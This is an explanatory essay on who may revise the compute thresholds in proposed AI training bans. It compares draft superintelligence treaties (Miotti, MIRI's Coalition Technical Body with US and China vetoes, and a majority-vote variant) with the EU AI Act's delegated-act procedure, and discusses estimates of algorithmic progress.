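# Expert bodies with power to revise the thresholds of prohibited AI

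## Why a prohibited AI threshold needs revising, and who could revise it

Several proposed laws and treaties on artificial intelligence would ban the training of AI models above a stated threshold. Most define the threshold by computation, the number of arithmetic steps computers carry out to train the model. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a threshold that prohibits a certain kind of model this year may permit it in two or three years. Whoever drafts the ban therefore also has to decide who may change the number, how quickly they can do it, and who can block a change. Governments have long faced a similar problem with chemical weapons, ozone-depleting substances, narcotic drugs and exports of sensitive goods, and they have solved it in quite different ways.

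### Why the line counts computation

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model does well on a large body of data. The computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^24. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and so can find out whether a ban covers the model without building it.

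A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model as a proxy for what the model can do, which is where any danger lies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this proxy on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all 809, it explained only 32 percent of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers got as much performance from their compute as others would from 61 times more. Compute is therefore a good proxy at the top of the range but a much poorer one below it, where a ban set well below today's largest training runs would apply.

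Regulators have practical reasons to accept compute thresholds despite their flaws. Compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find, count and withhold it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals and found that most use a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. The thresholds it lists for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, which suggests little agreement on where danger begins.

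### How fast a fixed line goes stale

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers train a model of a given ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold that starts at T must fall to T / r^t after t years to prohibit the same models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and leave training below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. The compute needed for a given ability would fall from the first number to the second in ln(100) / ln(r) years. If the thresholds hadn't changed by then, developers could build models as able as those the ban first covered without asking anyone's permission.

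The value of r is hard to estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Using more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, it found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is roughly a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers the period before developers began training models to reason at length.

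Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale and estimates 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose staff wrote the draft treaty above, measured catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a score that an earlier model has reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that this compute fell by 16x or about 60x a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

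| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Where a 10^24 line must stand after three years | Time until it reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.7 years |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted mean | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

None of these rates deserves much trust on its own. The 6x figure depends on how much ability a model gains from extra compute, which the researchers could work out for only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. In the MIRI data, the yearly fall was about 2x at one level of ability and nearly 30,000x at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and attributed the steep results to two inefficient models. The author reran the analysis without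 them and still got 16x and 44x. The commenter then withdrew the objection about those two models and agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up, but still considered the method unreliable. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. The rate is still disputed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates into a rate of about 2.5x, mainly to capture savings in running models, and noted that the sources differ by an order of magnitude.

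A low threshold might become outdated more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than 2x, and together they had reduced it by less than 10x. The big historical savings came mostly from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and those savings grow with the size of the training run. An improvement that saves a lot of compute at 10^25 FLOP may therefore save little at 10^22. The Epoch AI overview estimates from these results that efficiency improves about 2.2x a year at 10^23 FLOP, so the hundredfold drop would take 5.7 years. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this estimate extrapolates over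 five orders of magnitude, and it leaves out gains from later stages of training.

If large reductions in compute requirements depend on large training runs, a working ban might slow the erosion of its own threshold. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing. It also offers another explanation of the evidence, which is that growing compute may have led researchers to methods that favour large scale. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for ways to save compute at small scale instead, unless the law restricted that research too.

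The catch-up rates probably err in the other direction. Part of catch-up comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. If a ban holds, developers will have no new larger models to distill, so 16x to 60x may overstate how fast the threshold erodes for abilities that no model has yet reached. The fast rates remain relevant for abilities that existing models already have.

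Even the slow rates are fast compared with lawmaking. Mertens and colleagues report that in January 2023, scoring 15 percent on their main test took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Little more than two years later, a major developer had reached that score with about 2.5 × 10^21. A ban at 10^23 would have stopped the earlier model but permitted the later one. Heim and Koessler, two governance researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues, want revisions as often as "every couple of months". If reviews were yearly, the compute needed for a given capability would fall between reviews by a factor of three at the lowest rate in the table and by a factor of sixty at the highest.

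A late revision also does little about a dangerous model that someone has already trained. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 or more specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and that no state can easily prove to another that it has deleted every copy. The reviser also can't keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. As it falls, it reaches training runs that fit on small, unmonitored clusters, and in Barnett's limiting case a single consumer graphics chip is enough. Nobody can enforce a threshold that low, even if it remains in law.

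### What a compute line leaves out

A count of pre-training compute misses much of what now makes models better. Developers refine a model in post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. They can also let the finished model work longer on each question, which uses more inference compute (the compute used to run a model). The Epoch AI overview lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that the equivalent gain for early reasoning models was roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. So a model pre-trained with just under 10^24 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with well over that amount.

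A drafter can add post-training to the count. Inference is harder to include because it happens after the training that the law is supposed to control, and it has no natural end. Distillation raises a similar question about whose compute counts. In one early example from the same overview, distillation kept 97 percent of a model's ability with 3 percent of its compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should cover post-training and inference at all. A body that revises thresholds may therefore need the power to change what compute is counted as well as the number itself.

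A law could stop using compute as a proxy and ban abilities directly, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Someone would then have to judge test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of inference compute. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be no use to an amateur in a laboratory, a point Scholefield and colleagues take from the researcher Luca Righetti. Tests also require a model, so an ability threshold tends to catch the model after training, which is late for a prohibition. Both kinds of threshold rely on experts, because compute thresholds need frequent updating and ability thresholds need expert judgement in each case.

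### Prohibited thresholds and trigger thresholds

The threshold discussed so far is a prohibited threshold, above which training is illegal. Most thresholds in existing AI law are trigger thresholds, above which training stays legal but brings duties such as testing and reporting. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an example. The two kinds of threshold may need to be revised in opposite directions.

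A prohibited threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, for the reasons above. A trigger threshold may have to rise or fall, depending on its purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A trigger meant to single out the few developers at the frontier would have to rise at about that pace, or it will come to cover many ordinary models and generate more reports than the office reading them can handle. A trigger meant to catch every model above some level of ability has to fall, like a prohibited threshold. If a legislature leaves the purpose vague, whoever revises the number will decide which purpose it serves.

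The consequences of error also differ. A trigger set too low creates extra paperwork, while a prohibited threshold set too low makes harmless research an offence. If the prohibited threshold is set too high, it permits what the ban is meant to prevent.

### Who could move the line

A legislature can amend its own statute, which gives the change the most democratic weight, but the amendment has to compete with other legislative business for time. A minister can act by regulation within bounds set by the legislature, and so can a specialised agency, which has more expertise but is less directly accountable to voters. Under a treaty, the power can lie with a conference of member states. One draft that Scholefield and colleagues review would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to consider the threshold. Any of these bodies can also share the work with a standing body of technical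 experts.

An expert body's powers matter more than its name. If it can only advise, the minister or the conference can ignore it, though doing so may be politically damaging if the advice is public. A body with the right to propose has more power, because either nothing can change until it makes a proposal, or politicians can accept or reject its text but not rewrite it. A body with the power to decide changes the law by its own act, even if a parliament or a group of states can block the change afterwards. Advice from scientists cannot make a slow parliament act faster. Letting scientists decide would allow the law to keep up with the technology, but it would also mean that unelected experts determine what counts as a crime.

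That last worry is partly about legal certainty, the requirement that people can know in advance what the law forbids. Training runs can last for months, so a developer who starts a lawful run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and learns halfway through that the threshold has dropped to 5 × 10^23 needs to know whether to stop. A published timetable that lowered the threshold automatically would solve this without an expert body, but it would have to assume a value for r, which is uncertain. If the timetable assumed 3x a year and the true rate were 16x, the threshold would be about 150 times too high after three years. Someone therefore has to review the evidence and correct the threshold.

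Whoever can revise the threshold becomes worth influencing, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, the steering of a public body towards the interests of those it regulates or of another organised group. Developers often do not publish how much compute they used, so experts may depend on the companies for the facts. Outside research also has ties to interested groups. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, funded the study behind the 6x estimate, and two of its researchers co-wrote it, while the 16x and 60x figures come from an institute that campaigns for a ban. Neither tie shows that the estimates are skewed, but a technical body would have to choose among them, and after three years its choice would change the threshold by a factor of between 19 and 1,000.

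## Draft superintelligence treaties: an annual conference or a technical body

Draft treaties against superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) assume that compute thresholds will need changing, but they give that job to quite different bodies. A draft from 2023 relies on a yearly conference of all member states until those states found an agency. A draft from November 2025 sets up a technical body from the start and lets the United States and China each overrule it. Both are only proposals, but they are specific enough to show who would win a dispute over the threshold.

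### A yearly review in Geneva

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two thresholds. States would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Under Article III, member states would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. Article X adds a yearly conference to discuss changes to both thresholds.

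A duty to review the threshold is weaker than a duty to decide on it. Neither article sets a voting rule or a date on which a new threshold would become binding. If the states don't agree, the threshold presumably stays at 10^24 until they next meet. If they do agree, they may still need a formal amendment, which normally binds only the states that ratify it.

Miotti seems to have meant the conference as a stopgap. Article VI commits the states to negotiate in good faith over an international agency that "would be responsible for adjusting" both thresholds, but it sets no deadline. The agency would also do research on highly powerful AI, and it could lift the moratorium once it decided it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

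The draft's definition of an operation matters as much as the limit itself. Miotti counts only single-precision (32-bit) operations, but developers often train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. A developer that did so could argue that its run contained hardly any of the operations the treaty limits.

The other problem is that the ban in Article II covers possession and use as well as development, with no exception for existing models. Suppose a company lawfully trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the Geneva conference then lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^23. The company would have to stop using the model. States would find each reduction harder to agree on if it outlawed products already on sale.

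### What the technical body would control

The November 2025 draft, which Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI, bans training runs and leaves existing models in use. It has three thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, nobody may train a model. The number is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which leaves some margin for better algorithms.
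- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may do further training on a finished model, including any model that predates the agreement. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them openly. States can't recall those copies, but they can forbid large changes to them.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, developers need permission. Sixteen H100s, a specialised AI chip from Nvidia, would take about a week to reach this number. They cost about $500,000 together, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the line by accident.

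Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and may later admit others. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) is the permanent expert body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints for a four-year term, renewable once. The CTB coordinates chip tracking, reviews training runs and maintains the thresholds.

A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first show the CTB the training code, the data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on the CTB's AI Technique Whitelist. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the CTB can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs.

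The CTB can also grant carve-outs for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A carve-out can permit training above 10^24 FLOP, and Article IV sets no upper limit. The CTB could therefore raise the threshold for a chosen project without changing it for others. A Council member can veto a carve-out, but developers would still have good reason to lobby for one because it would be worth more to them than a small increase in the general limit.

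Article XIII lets the CTB test any model from a declared training run. The results inform decisions on whether to change the thresholds, the size of permitted chip clusters and the limits on research. Scher and colleagues want the tests to show what abilities each level of compute now produces. They also want the CTB to track new ways of getting more out of old models, such as better prompting.

These tests won't reveal the new techniques that would make the threshold outdated, because they cover only models from declared runs, which may use only whitelisted methods. Those techniques would appear in illegal projects or in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which developers don't declare. The draft bans the research that produces such techniques, and the CTB would also hear from inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers. But if some of that research continues despite the ban, the CTB's own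 test results could look reassuring for some time after the threshold had become outdated.

Developers would also struggle to check the CTB's reasoning. The CTB may give states a summary of the results, but the Director-General may release details only if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A company that had to abandon a project after a threshold change might never see the test that led to the change.

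The limits also depend on one another. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which makes secret violations impractical. If the CTB cut the threshold to 3 × 10^23, the same cluster would reach it in about seven months. Keeping the two-year margin would then mean cutting the permitted cluster to about five chips, but Scher and colleagues warn that clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

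### Does silence let a change through?

Three articles govern an ordinary change to a threshold, and they don't fit together well. Article IV lets the CTB "modify these thresholds" through the process in Article III. Article III has the CTB propose changes to technical definitions through its Director-General, gives each Council member a veto over the CTB's decisions, and requires consensus for every "proactive" decision of the Council itself. Article XIV repeats that the CTB may change definitions subject to the Council's veto, but reserves fundamental revisions for amendments, which the Council adopts by consensus.

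Either member can clearly stop an ordinary change by objecting to it. The difficulty comes when a member does nothing, as governments often do to avoid a decision.

Most of the wording suggests that the change would stand unless vetoed. A body that "may modify" a number can do more than suggest changes, and a veto has no effect until somebody uses it. In their notes on Article III, Scher and colleagues describe the technical body making rapid decisions that must "survive being vetoed". In MIRI's later, shorter *Summary*, the CTB also updates the thresholds as needed, and Council members may veto its decisions.

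The emergency power in Article III, however, suggests that ordinary changes to a threshold have to wait for something before they take effect, though the article doesn't specify what. The emergency power lets the Director-General change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Director-General would have no reason to use this power if ordinary changes also took effect at once and lasted for as long as nobody objected. Scher and colleagues also write in their notes on Article XIV that relaxing a threshold requires consensus in the Council.

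If Council members say nothing, a change probably takes effect, but a government that wanted to stall could make a respectable legal argument that it doesn't. One more sentence in Article III would settle this, such as a rule that a change takes effect sixty days after notice unless a Council member objects. That rule would also set a deadline for vetoes. Article III currently has none, so a member could apparently veto a change months after developers had adapted their work to it.

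Countries outside the Council have no vote on these decisions. They may recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. A country with a large AI industry but no Council seat would have to make its own companies comply with a threshold that the CTB and two foreign governments had chosen.

### An emergency cut and its expiry

The emergency power covers FLOP thresholds, the size of permitted chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. The Director-General may use it when "inaction poses a security risk".

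Suppose the CTB tests a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it gives real help with making a biological weapon. The Director-General cuts the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP the same day, which roughly offsets one year of algorithmic progress at the slower estimates. A developer elsewhere is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Article IV requires a state that discovers a run above the threshold to halt it, and only the CTB can let the run resume. The draft has no rule for runs that were lawful when they started, so this developer would probably have to stop.

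One Council member then approves the cut, and the other withholds approval without having to give a reason or even cast a vote. On day 31 the threshold returns to 10^24 FLOP. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a facility with 1,000 H100s could then complete a run of that size in about twelve days.

However, the government that wanted the cut can still stop such runs. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and Article IV lets either side withhold it, so that government can tell its inspectors to refuse everything above 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The stricter government therefore gets its way on every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, whatever the official threshold. This protects against danger but reduces legal certainty, because developers would learn the real limit only by applying.

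Runs below 10^22 FLOP do not need an inspector's approval. If they became dangerous, the CTB would have to lower the Monitored Threshold to control them, and an emergency cut to that threshold would also lapse after thirty days. A deadlock over the Monitored Threshold would therefore do the most harm, even though the Strict Threshold is the one that bans training.

The emergency clause covers "changes", so on its face the Director-General could raise a threshold as well as lower it. The condition about security risk makes raising one unlikely but doesn't exclude it. For example, a Director-General might permit a larger run to build a defence against a cyberattack already under way.

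A temporary increase in the threshold would be far more dangerous than a temporary cut. A one-month cut delays developers by a month. But if the limit rose to 10^25 FLOP for a month, about 3,900 H100s could finish a run ten times the size of the old maximum, and the model would still exist after the threshold came back down. Carve-outs already allow exceptional runs under supervision, so the drafters would lose little by limiting the emergency power to reductions.

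Article III also doesn't forbid the Director-General from issuing the same cut again on day 31. If repeats are allowed, the thirty-day limit does little to restrict how long a cut lasts. The objecting member might try to veto the new cut as a decision of the CTB. That member probably couldn't dismiss the Director-General on its own, because a recall appears to be a proactive decision, which needs consensus.

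National law adds another delay. The agreement binds states, so each state has to impose the limit on companies within its borders. A parliament that took more than a month to pass a law would finish after the emergency number had expired. To avoid this, member states would have to give the CTB's numbers automatic effect in advance, or give a minister the power to copy them into national law.

### Why both governments get a veto

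Scher and colleagues defend this structure mainly on political grounds. They argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their national security. They also argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to a change. Review by the Council is meant to stop overzealous officials from imposing "misguided restrictions" with little benefit. The need for consensus should protect the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them.

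The exit terms make a veto even more important to a great power. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and either surrender or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that, other states may still take action against it, including military strikes on its AI facilities as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. Few governments would accept those terms if others could also outvote them on the limits.

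The argument about resisting pressure has a weakness, though, because a government can get looser limits without proposing them. It can block each reduction while algorithmic progress makes the existing threshold less restrictive. Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban to slow that progress, which would make reductions seldom necessary. If the ban fails, the CTB will need frequent reductions, and either government can refuse them.

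*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the dangers of superintelligence, and is published on the book's website. It has the same 10^24 ban and almost the same emergency clause, but it resolves deadlock differently. Its Executive Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. If the Council can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Under this rule, one dissenting government could not have restored the old threshold on day 31 in the example above.

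Under the earlier draft, an ordinary change to a definition needs a majority vote of the Council, and a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote. The later draft lets a carve-out stand unless someone vetoes it. The earlier draft does treat silence as consent for amendments to the main text, which take effect if the Council recommends them and no member state rejects them within 90 days.

| Draft | Who changes the ban threshold | What happens without agreement |
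|---|---|---|
| Miotti | A yearly conference of all member states, later an agency | No rule given; the number presumably stays |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A technical secretariat, with a majority vote of a fifteen-member council | A vote after 24 hours decides |
| Scher and colleagues | The CTB, subject to a veto by the United States or China | The change fails, and an emergency change lapses after thirty days |

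The fifteen-member version would keep the threshold up to date more reliably, if it came into force. But it would let a majority consisting mostly of states without frontier AI companies set limits for the two countries that have most of those companies. Neither country seems likely to accept that. The two-member version is more diplomatically plausible, but it gives up most of the protection against deadlock.

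### Whether the halt has an exit

Some critics share MIRI's fear of superintelligence but would rather let AI development continue slowly under close control. They object that the draft halts development without a plan for ending the halt. Defenders reply that the draft creates a governing body that can change the limits, and that the body's future members will be better able than today's drafters to judge what is safe.

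The defenders are right that the CTB could propose higher thresholds and the Council could amend the rest of the agreement. Permitting superintelligence would require an amendment, because Article I bans it outright, whatever the FLOP limit. Both steps need the United States and China to agree, or at least not to object.

But the articles contain no test for when to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary, including a years-long record of solved problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open, and no article makes the CTB responsible for judging whether the conditions have been met. The CTB's tests under Article XIII are designed to detect signs of danger, so a clean result would support keeping a threshold where it is but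 wouldn't show that superintelligence was safe to build. Miotti does name a standard, compelling evidence of safety, but the agency that would judge the evidence doesn't exist.

Some of the conditions that campaigners want are not technical. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A body of experts could report on the scientific consensus, but it has no special standing to decide whether the public has consented. Under a treaty that followed the statement, governments would therefore have to make the final decision to lift the ban.

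Critics also doubt that the halt would last long enough for an orderly exit. Over several decades governments change and allies fall out, and one withdrawal could start a race. They add that alignment researchers learn more from capable models than from weak ones, so a strict limit may delay the work that is supposed to end the halt. The carve-outs partly address this, since a safety team could ask the CTB for permission to exceed the threshold. How much they would help depends on how readily the Director-General granted permits and whether both governments trusted the applicant. The Chinese government might distrust a permit for an American laboratory to train the world's largest model, even for safety research.

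Another complaint concerns the CTB's power over research. A CTB division with a representative from each member state decides which research is banned and can change the boundary later. The boundary isn't numerical, so researchers can't calculate whether an idea "materially" advances towards superintelligence the way a developer can calculate whether a run exceeds 10^24 FLOP. The division would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, which helps, but a researcher who has to ask before each project is close to needing a licence.

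### Audits instead of a ban

After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues proposed their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a trigger threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, their information security and how they run their organisations. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

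States could set the trigger low and revise it less often than a ban's threshold, if the institutes could handle the number of audits. But the experts would gain much more power over individual cases. A technical body under a ban changes a general rule, with a new number that everyone can read, while under the conditional treaty it decides whether a particular company may continue. It would base that decision on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. They quote the British institute's own view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

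When tests are this weak, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before they intervene, with Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". After an inconclusive test, a project could continue under Righetti's assumption but would have to stop under Miotti and Wasil's rule. Scher and colleagues place the burden on developers, and their Article II treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

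Membership could also be a problem. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies. Their list doesn't include China. A network that could pause American projects but not Chinese ones would be hard to defend in Washington, and a Chinese institute would have to join before the treaty could do what the MIRI draft attempts.

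Some other proposals in their review combine audits with bans. One, by Tolga Bilge, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, replaces the numbers with levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. Verbal standards like these don't become outdated when algorithms improve, but their meaning changes whenever the assessors change their minds, and developers may not be told.

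### Before a technical body exists

None of these bodies could start work soon. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement is missing, and they outline an illustrative series of steps towards it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited information sharing. They would then warn each other of training runs above "agreed thresholds". They would negotiate the ban itself only after that, and the final agreement would create the CTB.

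On this path diplomats would choose the first thresholds, which would trigger a warning to the other government but ban nothing. The two governments would have to revise them by direct negotiation, with no Director-General to act in an emergency. The thresholds might go out of date several times before the treaty created anyone with the power to change them. By then each government would be used to controlling the thresholds itself and would have to hand part of that control to the CTB, which may explain why Scher and colleagues let each government keep a veto.

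## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold the Commission can amend

The European Union already has a compute threshold in force under the AI Act, which became law in August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, can each block a change, but they can only make one themselves by passing new legislation. France asked for an update in January 2025, but there was no public sign of one by late November 2026.

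### Duties above 10^25 FLOP

The Act covers "general-purpose" AI models, roughly those that can do a wide range of tasks, and puts heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact, whatever its training compute.

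This is a trigger threshold, so crossing 10^25 creates duties for a developer but does not itself break the law. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer may train a model above the threshold and sell it in Europe, but must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission may evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. It could therefore take a model off the European market, but only after making a decision about that particular model.

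A developer can also contest the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will. It may then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission isn't persuaded. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) nevertheless expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it provides a clear cutoff, while the rest of the test is vague. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training, but they can't calculate whether it will meet that definition.

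*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, which counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Post-training compute therefore probably counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but inference compute used after release does not.

Developers near the threshold may also disagree with regulators about whether their models exceed it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes two ways to estimate a model's training compute. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of data, as in the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips by their running time and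 the speed they actually achieve. Suppose 3,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second run for 100 days. At 40 percent of peak speed they perform 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies, but at 35 percent they perform 9.1 × 10^24 and it doesn't. The Commission mostly has to rely on the developer's own figures.

### Designating a model below the line

When the Commission designates a model individually, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of them is about compute. The others include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can amend these criteria, as well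 as the compute threshold, by delegated act.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate and designate the model, but doesn't have to do either. The panel can't vote on the 10^25 threshold or veto a change to it. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, so for ten months there was no panel to send alerts.

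*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, partly because of its specialised inputs and outputs. Lowering the general threshold to 10^24 would also bring ESM3 under the presumption, along with dozens of ordinary language models, whereas designation would apply to ESM3 alone. However, the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is "general-purpose", which is open to doubt.

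### How a delegated act changes the number

Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission makes under a power in an existing law. Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state. It normally also publishes the draft and takes public comments for four weeks. None of these people has a vote.
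2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If one of them objects, the act fails. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, it can take effect sooner.
4. If neither objects in time, the act enters into force.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, restated these rules and added two new powers to them. As before, a change goes through unless someone stops it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is unclear on whether a change would go through in the same way.

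Parliament can block a new threshold only with a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments, so France and Germany couldn't block one by themselves. Neither institution can amend the Commission's delegated act. If the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament would have to accept the Commission's number or keep the old one.

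The procedure is quick by legislative standards but slow compared with algorithmic progress. During a six-month objection period, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the slowest rate in the first section's table and by 7.7 at the fastest. The Commission also needs time to prepare the draft.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the rule that either institution may revoke the Commission's power to change the compute threshold at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after publication and doesn't undo changes already in force. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission has to report on it by about November 2028, and the power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by about May 2029.

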